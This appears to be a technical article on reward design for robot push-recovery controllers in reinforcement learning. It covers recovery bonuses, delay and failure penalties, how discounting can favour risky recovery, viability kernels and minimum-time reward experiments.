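# Rewarding Quick Recovery and Penalising Delay in Robot Controllers under Uncertainty

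## What a recovery reward is and what it is meant to do

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the designer's formula turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that it collects more reward. A recovery reward is the part of the formula that covers what happens after a disturbance such as a push or a slip. It adds reward for bringing the robot back to a safe condition, and subtracts reward for the time this takes and for ending in a fall or a collision. Designers usually use recovery rewards for legged robots, because these lose their balance easily and have little time to regain it.

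*Bracing for Impact* (2025), a paper on humanoids that catch themselves with their arms, defines a push as a sudden force that makes the robot deviate from its stable course. The robot typically has less than half a second to respond. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) used a reward to train a single controller to handle such pushes on the Unitree H1-2 humanoid, without scripting its responses. In simulation, the robot used its ankles to absorb pushes of 50 to 100 newtons and moved its hips in response to pushes of 100 to 200 newtons. It took a step when pushed with 200 to 300 newtons, and above that it braced with its hands before standing upright again.

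*RecoverFormer* (2026) puts the smaller Unitree G1 through similar shoves in simulation. The tilt of the torso peaks within 0.15 seconds and dies away within 1.5 seconds. At 50 commands a second, the controller has about 75 commands to restore the robot's balance.

### States, actions and the return

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the torso, and which feet touch the ground. An action is one command to the motors, which on the H1-2 is a set of target joint positions. A control step is the interval between one command and the next. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. A stochastic controller is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state and chooses an action at random according to those probabilities.

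The controller seldom receives the robot's full state. The one that Poddar and colleagues trained receives joint readings, the rotation and tilt of the body, and its own previous command. It does not receive the position of the centre of mass, because a robot cannot estimate that reliably while falling. The reward can still use this position, because a simulator computes the reward during training and the finished robot does not need the reward.

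An episode is one run, from a starting state to a fall, a success or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here r with a subscript is the reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It shrinks the weight of a reward with each step of waiting, so it slightly favours speed by itself. Poddar and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over all the runs that chance could produce.

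### Where the randomness comes from

The most obvious of several sources of chance is the disturbance, a random event that moves the robot away from its intended state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the next state of the world as a function of the current state, the action and a random term. A shove or a slippery patch of floor belongs in that random term.

The textbook models sensor noise with a separate random term, in the function that turns the state of the world into what the controller observes. At first only the reading is wrong, but the error becomes a disturbance once the controller acts on it and moves the robot out of place. Poddar and colleagues prepared for this by adding random errors of up to 0.1 radians, nearly six degrees, to the joint angles that the controller received in training.

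The model can also be wrong. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a load with an unknown mass distribution. A robot that is heavier than its simulated version is heavier at every step, so the resulting errors add up, whereas random noise would partly cancel out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this kind of uncertainty "parameter uncertainty" and separates it from the "inherent uncertainty" of a system that behaves randomly even when its designer knows it perfectly. Parameter uncertainty affected the H1-2. It stood up in all ten hardware trials, but in three of them its joints then began to oscillate rapidly and the operators intervened. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to a difference in damping between the simulated and real joints.

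The last source is the controller itself. Choosing actions randomly during training helps the algorithm find better actions than the ones it already favours, but when the robot is close to falling, one unlucky choice can be enough to make it fall. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, examined this on a small grid world with forbidden squares. They gave the controller a bonus for spreading its probabilities over many actions. As they raised the bonus, the most likely path moved further from the forbidden squares, which made it more robust to random errors in the actions but also slower to reach the target. A penalty on delay works against this safety margin because it favours faster paths.

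### Averages and rare falls

Training for the highest average return does not rule out an occasional disaster. García and Fernández illustrate this with two policies from a 1994 example by Matthias Heger. Ignoring a small term common to both, the first policy returns 311 on average and 44 in the worst case, while the second returns 310 every time. An algorithm that maximises average return selects the first policy, which gains 1 on average but can return 266 less than the second.

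Ranking policies by their worst case instead would put the second policy first, but this criterion doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. García and Fernández report that a learning algorithm based on it was extremely pessimistic when Chris Gaskett tested it on a simulated cliff walk with random events. The problem is worse for a legged robot, because a hard enough push will always knock it over. If pushes of any strength can occur, the worst case under every policy is a fall, so the criterion does little to distinguish between policies.

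The designer of a recovery reward therefore usually keeps average return as the objective and adds a penalty for falling. If the penalty is 100 and the robot falls once in a thousand disturbances, falls lower the average return by 0.1 per disturbance. Training will then favour a behaviour that causes these falls if it raises the rest of the return by more than 0.1 per disturbance. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. A penalty in the objective belongs to the lowest level, which only encourages the controller to respect a limit. The middle level requires the controller to stay within the limit with a stated probability, and the highest requires it to do so always.

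### Safe, disturbed and doomed

Before assigning reward values, the designer classifies the robot's states. The safe set contains the states in which the designer considers the robot out of danger, such as standing upright and nearly still. Failure is the event the controller should avoid. A disturbed state is any state outside the safe set that is not yet a failure. The recovery time is the number of control steps from when the robot leaves the safe set until it returns, as the designer defines a return.

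Designers of similar robots define failure differently. *RecoverFormer* counts a run as a success only if the robot never tilts beyond 45 degrees and stands stably again within 10 seconds, so a robot on the floor has failed. Poddar and colleagues let the episode continue when the robot is on the floor, and end it early only for worse events, such as a violent impact of the torso or two seconds without any rise. Their average recovery time, over 10,000 simulated trials from poses that ranged from a squat to lying face up, was 5 seconds, or 250 steps at 50 commands a second. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the second or so that the G1 needs after a shove, because the two measure different events.

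Some disturbed states offer no way back. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, picture a robot driving along a shelf. Failure is the moment it hits the ground and breaks. Between the edge and the ground it has not failed yet, but no command to the wheels will help. The viability kernel is the set of states from which failure can still be avoided for ever, and here it is the shelf. In symbols, with φ the path that the robot follows from state x under controller u:

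$$X_V = \{\, x : \text{there is a controller } u \text{ such that } \varphi_x^u(t) \text{ is not a failure at any time } t \,\}$$

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) calls the states outside the kernel unviable. They matter for a recovery reward because the controller makes its real mistake at the step when it leaves the kernel, before the robot falls.

Viability only requires avoiding failure, so a robot that could stagger forever without falling is in the kernel even if it can never return to the safe set. The definition fits best when the future is predictable. Massiani and colleagues worked with deterministic dynamics, and they point out that under random disturbances there may be no state from which a controller can rule out failure. In that case, they advise bounding the risk instead.

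The kernel is also hard to compute. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) notes that few tools exist for it, even where the fallen states are precisely known. Engineers of legged robots often use a stand-in, the capture point, which is the place where the robot must step to stop its fall. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg, the point lies at

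$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}}$$

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal velocity, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity. Take a robot of 35 kg, the mass of the G1, and push it with 150 newtons for a tenth of a second. The push adds about 0.43 metres per second. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres up, the capture point moves by about 11 centimetres. As long as it stays within the area under the feet, the robot can keep its balance where it stands; once it lies outside, the model calls for a step.

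### The basic reward

With the states sorted, the recovery reward needs three positive numbers: a recovery bonus B, a delay penalty c and a failure penalty P. For a step that begins in a disturbed state, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if the robot is still in a disturbed state afterwards} \\ B - c & \text{if the step completes the recovery} \\ -P - c & \text{if the step ends in failure} \end{cases}$$

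Under this formula, a step that begins in the safe set has zero reward. Without discounting, a recovery that takes T steps has a return of B − cT, and a failure after T steps has a return of −P − cT. With B = 10, c = 1 and P = 50, a recovery in 4 steps has a return of 6, a recovery in 9 steps has a return of 1, and a fall after 3 steps has a return of −53. A quick recovery therefore has a higher return than a slow one, and with these numbers a slow recovery has a much higher return than a fall.

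The delay penalty penalises the controller for time spent outside the safe set. This delay is different from latency, the lag between sensing, command and movement, which *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys.

A robot normally has some other job, such as walking to a place or carrying a box, and the designer adds the recovery terms to the reward for that job. This is a case of reward shaping, which Massiani and colleagues contrast with the sparsest possible reward, one that is zero except for success at the task. Designers rarely use such a reward because a controller that starts from random movements may hardly ever succeed, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. They use a denser reward instead, with bonuses and penalties along the way. Massiani and colleagues count a penalty for failing as shaping too, and they ask whether the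 best policy under the new reward is still the best one for the original task. A special form called potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Terms like B, c and P have no such guarantee, and designers often add them precisely because the policy should change. For example, a robot rewarded only for distance walked might do well on average with a gait that occasionally makes it fall.

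Published recovery rewards seldom consist of these terms alone. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* comes close, as it trains its recovery policy with a reward for reaching stability as soon as possible. Poddar and colleagues use a much denser reward. At every step, it rises as the centre of mass gets closer to standing height and falls as the capture point strays from the edge of the area under the feet. It also rewards upward movement while the robot is below standing height, adds a bonus for staying in the episode and penalises ending it early. No term explicitly penalises delay, but lying on the floor for another second still reduces the robot's total reward, because it forgoes a second of rewards for height.

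It is harder to tell how much the dense terms matter. Poddar and colleagues trained a second controller without the capture-point terms, and the robot ended every episode stuck, compared with about 7% of episodes for the full version. But they also removed the gradual increase in difficulty during training and the extra balance information given to the part of the algorithm that estimates returns. The comparison shows that the three components together help, but not how much of the effect comes from the reward.

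### A careful step or a lunge

A small example is enough to show what the three numbers have to settle. A shove has left a robot in a disturbed state, and the controller has two ways to respond:

| Response | Steps until it is over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Step carefully | 6 | recovery for certain |
| Lunge | 2 | recovery with probability 0.9, fall with probability 0.1 |

The episode ends when the robot recovers or falls, and it includes no second shove and none of the robot's other work. The robot starts inside the viability kernel because the careful step always saves it. The lunge is four time steps faster, but it can fail, perhaps because the foot sometimes lands on a slippery patch. The cause does not matter as long as the controller cannot know beforehand whether the lunge will work.

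Under the basic reward, the careful step incurs the delay penalty c six times and then earns the bonus B. The lunge incurs c twice, then earns B with probability 0.9 or incurs the penalty P with probability 0.1. A stochastic controller can also mix the two, choosing each with some probability. The sizes of B, c and P, which the designer sets, determine which response has the higher expected return.

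## Defining recovery and putting a price on delay

The careful step and the lunge differ in how long the robot takes to recover. To measure that time, the designer has to decide which moment counts as recovery. This choice can change what the controller learns even if the reward values stay the same.

### When the robot counts as recovered

Suppose the safe set limits only the tilt of the torso. After a shove, the robot swings back within the limit at step 4, overshoots and leaves it at step 6, then returns at step 9 and stays. By step 12 it is nearly still. If entering the safe set is enough, the recovery time is 4. If the robot must also be nearly still, the recovery time is 12. If it must stay in the safe set for ten steps, the recovery time can be either 9, when the hold starts, or 19, when it ends, as long as the designer makes the same choice for every run.

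A reward for touching the safe set gives the controller no reason to brake. If the episode ends when the robot touches the set, the overshoot at step 6 doesn't affect the return. A speed limit makes the controller slow the robot down before it arrives, but a swaying robot can still meet the limit because it stops for an instant at the end of each swing. A hold time excludes these momentary stops because the robot gets the bonus only if it stays in the set. However, an untrained controller seldom keeps a robot upright for ten steps in a row, so it will rarely get the bonus early in training.

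Measuring only whether a robot reaches its target can hide whether it stays there. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) compares two trained controllers for a simulated robot arm, one that outputs target joint angles and one that outputs changes to the current angles. Each had 125 steps to bring the tip of the arm to a small target. They reached it in 96.5% and 96.4% of episodes respectively, but the first jittered and left the target about 22 times per episode on average. The second left it in only 5% of episodes and spent 99 steps there, compared with 42 for the first.

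On legged robots the same gap can lead to a crash. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target position by the end of an episode. When the reward period was too short, the controller learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulator then reset the robot, but a real one would have hit the ground. Making the period one second long forced the robot to stop in a stable posture.

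Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn the idea of a hold time into a formal definition. They use signal temporal logic, a language for stating when conditions must be true. With φ standing for "the robot is in the safe set", their definition is

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi \;\mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi$$

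In words, the robot is outside the safe set until some moment at most α steps away, then stays inside for β steps. With α = 10 and β = 5, the swaying robot above does not satisfy this definition, because its first return lasts only two steps. A looser formula, which engineers often call stability, is satisfied by any return within α steps that lasts for β steps, including the one at step 9. The looser version is usually more practical for a training reward, since a controller that overshoots once can still receive the bonus by settling down. Recovery time should then be counted from the first exit, because restarting the count at step 6 would make the recovery appear to take only three steps.

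Speed and durability can conflict. Chen and colleagues score each recovery by how long before the deadline it came and how much longer than required it lasted. A recovery that scores (3, 3) is faster but less durable than one that scores (2, 5), and they don't rank either above the other. A reward has to be a single number, so its designer has to decide how to weigh speed against durability. One way is to fix the hold time and penalise each step before it.

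Continuing the delay penalty while the robot holds its posture adds the same amount to every recovery, so it does not change the comparison between fast and slow recoveries. Counting the steps of the hold matters more, because whether the next step earns the bonus depends on how long the robot has already been in the safe set. This count therefore belongs in the state, and the controller or the part of the algorithm that estimates returns should receive it.

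### Four ways to reward speed

The simplest way to reward speed is to use only a delay penalty, a fixed amount c subtracted at each step until recovery. Without discounting, the expected return is −c times the mean recovery time, so the best policy is the one with the shortest mean recovery time, whatever the size of c. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) states this result for policies that are certain to recover. If a policy has any chance of never recovering, its mean recovery time and expected total penalty are both infinite.

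This makes the undiscounted charge a strong incentive to recover at all. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, show that the plan with the highest expected reward is then sure to reach the goal, provided that some plan can do so. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, point out that this guarantee holds for the optimal policy and can fail when a controller relies on learned estimates. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds* bounds the mean time for a controller that looks ahead using an estimate of the steps remaining. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, where ε is below one half, the mean time is at most the best possible mean divided by 1 − 2ε. With an error of a quarter of a step, the bound is already twice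 the best mean time. A learned estimate is unlikely to be that accurate for a robot that needs 250 steps to get up.

A bonus B for recovering rewards speed only if later rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the robot earns B whether it recovers in 4 steps or 400. If the discount factor is γ, a bonus received on step T adds γ<sup>T−1</sup>B to the return. The exponent is T−1 because the first reward in an episode is not discounted.

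A dense reward for closeness typically subtracts the distance to the target state at every step. This rewards staying near the target, which is not quite the same as recovering quickly. Suppose one recovery passes through distances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, while another stays at a distance of 1 for seven steps and then reaches 0. The distances total 10 for the faster recovery and 7 for the slower one, so the penalty favours the slower one. The penalty also gives the robot little incentive to finish if it can stay a small distance from the target indefinitely.

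Rudin and colleagues had a different objection. When a robot can head straight to its target, a continuous penalty on distance favours the fastest possible motion, close to a "bang-bang" solution in which the motors switch between their extremes. It also penalises slowing down or taking a detour. This can hinder recovery, because a robot on its back may have to roll over before it can rise, and a reward for height gives no credit for rolling over.

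They chose a fourth method, which is to reward the result only at a deadline. An episode lasted six seconds, and in the last second the robot earned

$$r = \frac{1}{T_r}\,\frac{1}{1+\lVert x-x^*\rVert^2}$$

where x is its position, x* the target and T<sub>r</sub> the length of the reward period. How it got there did not affect this reward, so the controller could slow down, or go round an obstacle, at no cost to the main task. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs 0.4 metres high with at least 95% success, compared with 0.2 metres when it earned the same reward throughout the episode. The widest gap it could cross rose from 0.65 to 1.2 metres. Rudin and colleagues did not tune the continuous version any further, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, and their task was to reach a place and not to recover from a push.

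If a controller earns a fixed bonus only when it recovers by step D, its expected return is proportional to the probability of recovering by then. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) calls maximising this probability the stochastic on-time arrival problem. Its solution can differ from the one that minimises mean time. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates the difference with a commuter. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but 71 minutes in heavy traffic, while the train gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes in 99% of cases. A commuter who must arrive within 40 minutes with 95% probability can therefore take the train, even though driving has the lowest average time of any option.

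With a deadline, the best action depends on how much time is left. When little time remains, a risky lunge may be the only response that can still earn the bonus, while the same posture with more time left calls for a careful step. Rudin and colleagues therefore gave the controller the remaining time as an input. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) did the same, and its walking controller earns its reward for position only in the last second. For push recovery, the countdown would have to start at the shove, so the robot would need to detect the shove. After the deadline, this bonus gives the robot no reason to recover unless the designer combines it with another reward.

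Discounting can also encourage delay when a task has a deadline. Rudin and colleagues penalised effort throughout the episode, and found that their controller waited and then ran to the target at the last moment, because postponing the penalties reduced their weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 250 steps away has only 8% of its full weight. They had to add a penalty for standing still far from the target. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) observes that rewards of this type also generally need extensive shaping before the robot moves smoothly, and uses recorded animal motion to help with this.

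### How discounting favours gambles

Most training algorithms use a discount factor below 1, and Rudin and colleagues say that PPO, the popular algorithm they used, needs it for stability. This changes what a charge per step optimises. Over a recovery of T steps, the discounted charges add up to

$$-c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) = -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The only part that depends on the recovery is γ<sup>T</sup>. The same is true of the arrival bonus, since γ<sup>T−1</sup>B equals γ<sup>T</sup> times B/γ. Adding the two and taking the mean gives the expected return under the basic reward:

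$$E[G] = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{B}{\gamma}\right)E[\gamma^T]$$

The number in the large brackets is positive and the same for every policy, so both rewards, alone or together, rank policies by the mean of γ<sup>T</sup>. Changing B or c does not affect the ranking. *SUN* (2026) uses the same expression for the value of a goal that ends the episode, with γ<sup>T</sup> counted as zero if the robot never arrives. This assumes that only recovery ends the episode. If a fall ends it, the delay penalty also stops, and the formula no longer applies.

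The mean of γ<sup>T</sup> depends on how T is distributed, not only on its mean. With γ = 0.9, shortening a recovery from 2 steps to 1 raises γ<sup>T</sup> by 0.09, but shortening one from 10 steps to 9 raises it by only 0.039. The function is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out, so recovering a few steps early raises γ<sup>T</sup> by more than recovering the same number of steps late lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the mean, so an uncertain recovery time never scores lower than a certain one with the same mean.

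With discounting, a response whose recovery time varies can score higher than a fixed-time response, even if its mean recovery time is longer. For example, one response always takes 5 steps, and another takes 1 or 10 steps with equal probability, which is 5.5 on average. With γ = 0.9, the first scores 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.590 and the second scores (0.9 + 0.9<sup>10</sup>)/2 = 0.624, the same as a certain recovery in about 4.5 steps. The table compares the two under different rewards. The arrival bonus is 0.9, so its discounted value for a recovery in T steps is exactly γ<sup>T</sup>.

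| Reward | 5 steps for certain | 1 or 10 steps | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 1 per step, no discounting | −5 | −5.5 | certain recovery |
| Charge of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −4.10 | −3.76 | gamble |
| Arrival bonus of 0.9, γ = 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.624 | gamble |
| Bonus of 1 by step 4, no discounting | 0 | 0.5 | gamble |
| Bonus of 1 by step 6, no discounting | 1 | 0.5 | certain recovery |

A discount factor of 0.9 is low for a robot. With 0.99, the certain recovery scores 0.951 and the gamble 0.947, so the preference reverses. For a moderate spread of recovery times, a gamble is worth about as much as a certain recovery in

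$$E[T] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert\ln\gamma\rvert\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$$

steps. At γ = 0.99, every 200 units of variance offset about one step of the mean. After a shove, when recovery times differ by only a few steps, the effect is negligible. It is large for a robot getting up from the floor. If that takes 250 steps on average with a standard deviation of 100, the variance is worth about 50 steps, so training would prefer this behaviour to one that always takes 210.

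The most serious case is a robot that may never recover. With discounting, a penalty of c per step totals c/(1−γ) even if it continues forever, which is 100 at c = 1 and γ = 0.99. One way of getting up might always take 250 steps, while another takes 50 steps half the time and otherwise leaves an arm stuck under the torso for good. The reliable method scores 0.99<sup>250</sup> = 0.08, and the risky one scores 0.5 × 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 0.30, so training would favour a controller that fails half the time. With a discount factor of 0.999, the scores are 0.78 and 0.48, and training would favour the reliable method.

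Researchers in robot planning noticed the connection with risk decades ago. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, argued that a planner should sometimes seek risk. Their example is a robot in a race where only first place counts. If it is slightly slower than its rivals, it should take chances. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, then proved that maximising a discounted reward for reaching a goal is the same as penalising each action without discounting and maximising the average of a convex exponential function of the total. This is the γ<sup>T</sup> result in terms of utility theory. Koenig and Liu later described risk-seeking behaviour as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

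Koenig's thesis also gives an example of how far this optimism can go, in which a simulated robot has to build a stack of coloured blocks. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works, while placing one block on another takes one minute and succeeds one time in ten. The plan with the shortest average time takes six minutes and involves no luck. Once the discount factor falls below about 0.39 per minute, a plan that relies on luck becomes the best, and below about 0.01 the best plan takes 21 minutes on average but might finish in three. A controller that issues 50 commands a second with γ = 0.99 discounts far more steeply than this, by a factor of 0.61 every second.

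Economists reached the same conclusion about people. A time lottery pays a fixed prize on a random date. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, note that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer such a lottery to receiving the same prize on its average date. In their experiment, which used real incentives, almost all subjects violated this prediction. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), only 2.9% of the subjects sought risk in all five choices, 12.4% avoided it in all five, and the rest were mixed. These choices were about prizes and don't settle how a robot should behave, but they suggest that a designer who sets γ to 0.99 out of habit may be giving the robot a preference for uncertain timing that few people share.

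Raising γ is the simplest remedy, though it can make training less stable. For planners, Koenig and Liu propose deleting the states from which the robot can't reach the goal, so that no plan can risk entering them. Koenig proved that if the robot can reach the goal from every remaining state, the best plan under discounting always reaches it. The method needs a model that identifies the states to delete. It also removes every action that might lead to one, which could be almost every action for a legged robot under random pushes.

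A discounted score still contains some information about speed. If the mean of γ<sup>T</sup> is V, splitting the runs into those that recover within n steps and the rest gives

$$P(T\le n) \ge \frac{V-\gamma^{n+1}}{1-\gamma^{n+1}}$$

*SUN* proves a bound of this kind. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0.8 means that at least 69% of runs recover within 100 steps. The score alone does not show whether any remaining runs recover slightly late or never.

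### Minimum-time rewards in experiments

A charge per step tells the controller nothing about whether it is getting closer, so many designers expect it to train badly. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target in a plane. The easy version of the task has a large target and the hard version a small one. They compared three rewards:

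| Name | Reward per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | on reaching the target at near-zero speed |

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 controllers with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, and ran each controller for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. Controllers trained with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it for longer. When scored with the guiding reward, they did about as well on the easy task as the controllers trained with that reward, and better on the hard task. However, their training was slower and varied more from run to run.

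Vasan and colleagues describe the minimum-time task as undiscounted, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the controllers were maximising the mean of γ<sup>T</sup>. The contact reward has almost the same optimum, because a controller that reaches the target after T steps and stays there collects roughly γ<sup>T</sup>/(1−γ), which also ranks policies by the mean of γ<sup>T</sup>. The gap between these two groups must therefore come mostly from how training proceeded, or from the stricter condition for success, since only the minimum-time task required the arm to stop. That condition might explain why the arm stayed on the target for longer, but it is unlikely to explain why it arrived sooner.

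An arm that wanders off may never reach its target, so episodes need a time limit, but the limit complicates the penalty for delay. When time ran out, Vasan and colleagues moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target and let the episode continue. They also added a penalty for the time that a reset would take on a real robot. A controller therefore can't escape the penalties by timing out. With a penalty of 1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a controller that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −(3 × 120 + 25) = −385.

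The time limit also affected how often an untrained controller hit the target by chance, and that hit rate predicted whether training would succeed. The arm has no time to reach the target if the limit is too short, and can stay stuck somewhere uninformative if it is too long. Vasan and colleagues concluded that an average of 10 hits in 20,000 steps is enough. At that rate, with their settings, about one in eight batches of training data contains a hit.

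They applied this rule to four real robots, each of which learned from camera images, starting from scratch:

| Robot | Episode ends when | Time limit | Chance hits in 20,000 steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | a bean bag fills 12% of the image | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm | a red target fills 1.5% of the image | 6 s | 14.4 | 1.1 |
| Create mobile robot | a green note fills 20% of the image | 15 s | 18.8 | 1.25 |
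| Vector mobile robot | the charger symbol is centred and fills about 25% | 30 s | 11 | 4.4 |

All four robots learned their tasks, in five runs each. On the two arms, Vasan and colleagues found the minimum-time controllers only marginally faster than ones trained on a guiding reward, a much smaller gain than in simulation. None of the four tasks required the robot to hold its position, and none of these robots can lose its balance. The experiments therefore support the charge per step as a way to reward fast arrival, but they provide little evidence about a robot that may fall on the way.

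Later work has narrowed the claim. Weihing and Eivazi say their results contradict those of Vasan and colleagues, because a sparse reward failed and a dense one succeeded when the arm had to find a one-centimetre target anywhere within its reach. Their sparse reward was +1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, so they did not test a penalty for each step. The sparse reward's failure also fits the rule about chance hits. An untrained controller needed about two million steps to earn its first reward, or 0.01 hits per 20,000 steps, which is a thousandth of the threshold.

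*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a controller to turn a crystal to a target orientation, with a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 100 on arrival. Training was slower than with a dense reward, as Vasan and colleagues also found, but the final performance was the same. The advantage they found in the finished controllers therefore does not appear in every task.

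A dense reward can also measure progress in time instead of distance. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on videos of a task to estimate how far apart in time two frames are, and used its estimates to reward each step of progress. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the method beat the hand-written dense rewards in final success rate and speed of learning, and reached nearly perfect success on nine. For recovery, such a reward could credit a robot for rolling over, even before it starts to rise, if the videos showed that standing up usually follows. The reward would reflect the pace and style of the recorded recoveries.

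Before training with a hand-written recovery reward, a designer can count how often an untrained controller earns it by chance. At 50 commands a second, 20,000 steps take less than seven minutes of robot time. The threshold of 10 hits comes from one algorithm with particular settings, so it is only a rough guide for the large parallel simulations that legged robots usually train in. If the untrained controller almost never completes the hold, the designer can start with a shorter hold and lengthen it as training proceeds. Vasan and colleagues did something similar in a demonstration with their two arms, gradually tightening the condition for reaching the target.

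## Weighing a failure against a delay

In the running example, the careful step has a return of B − 6c and the lunge has an expected return of 0.9B − 2c − 0.1P. The lunge has the higher return when

$$0.9B - 2c - 0.1P > B - 6c, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad B + P < 40c$$

With B = 10 and c = 1, the dividing line is P = 30:

| Failure penalty P | Careful step | Lunge | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
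| 20 | 4 | 5 | the lunge |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | neither |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | the careful step |

A robot that falls incurs the failure penalty and also loses the bonus, so both discourage risky moves. Starting from P = 20, raising the bonus to 25 deters the lunge as much as raising the penalty to 35. Mixing the two responses never does better than choosing the better one, because the mixture's return lies between their returns.

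The same calculation works for any pair of responses. If one response saves n steps and adds q to the probability of a fall, it has the higher return when

$$q < \frac{c\,n}{B+P}$$

The ratio c/(B + P) is therefore the largest added risk of falling that is worth taking to save one step. It is 3.3 percentage points at P = 20 and 1.7 at P = 50. The lunge adds 2.5 percentage points for each step it saves, so it is worthwhile at P = 20 but not at P = 50.

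Together, B, P and c set how much extra risk of falling is acceptable to save time, even if the designer didn't intend to set it, and that risk can be surprisingly high. At 50 commands a second, saving one second saves 50 steps. With P = 50, this increases the expected reward unless it raises the chance of falling by about 83 percentage points or more. A designer who would tolerate only one extra fall in a thousand attempts for each second saved needs B + P to be at least 50,000 times c.

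Discounting also raises the penalty needed to deter the lunge, because the careful step earns its bonus later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 33 instead of 30. With a factor of 0.9, it has to exceed 55, so P = 50 would no longer be enough.

### Random actions at the edge of a cliff

The running example assumes that the controller carries out the response it chooses. During training, it also takes random actions, which can change which route is best. The standard illustration is cliff walking, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The controller moves around a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between them are a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and puts the controller back at the start.

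The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves, while a detour along the top row takes 17. The controller makes the move it considers best 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random, so it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff. Over ten such squares, the chance of falling is about 22% per crossing, which is far too great a risk to take to save four moves. A controller that never moved at random could take the edge route safely.

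Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, learn different routes here. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, each algorithm shifts its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In the SARSA target, a′ is the action the controller takes next, even if that action is random. The Q-learning target uses the best next action instead, so a random step off the cliff doesn't lower the estimate for walking along the edge. During training, Q-learning learns the edge route and keeps falling off, while SARSA learns the longer, safer route and collects more reward. If the share of random moves gradually shrinks to zero, both end up with the edge route.

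How wide a safety margin a robot needs depends partly on whether its finished controller will still act randomly. PPO, the algorithm Rudin and colleagues used, is like SARSA in that it estimates returns from runs that include the controller's own random actions. If the designer switches the randomness off after training, the robot may keep a wider margin than it needs and recover more slowly than it could.

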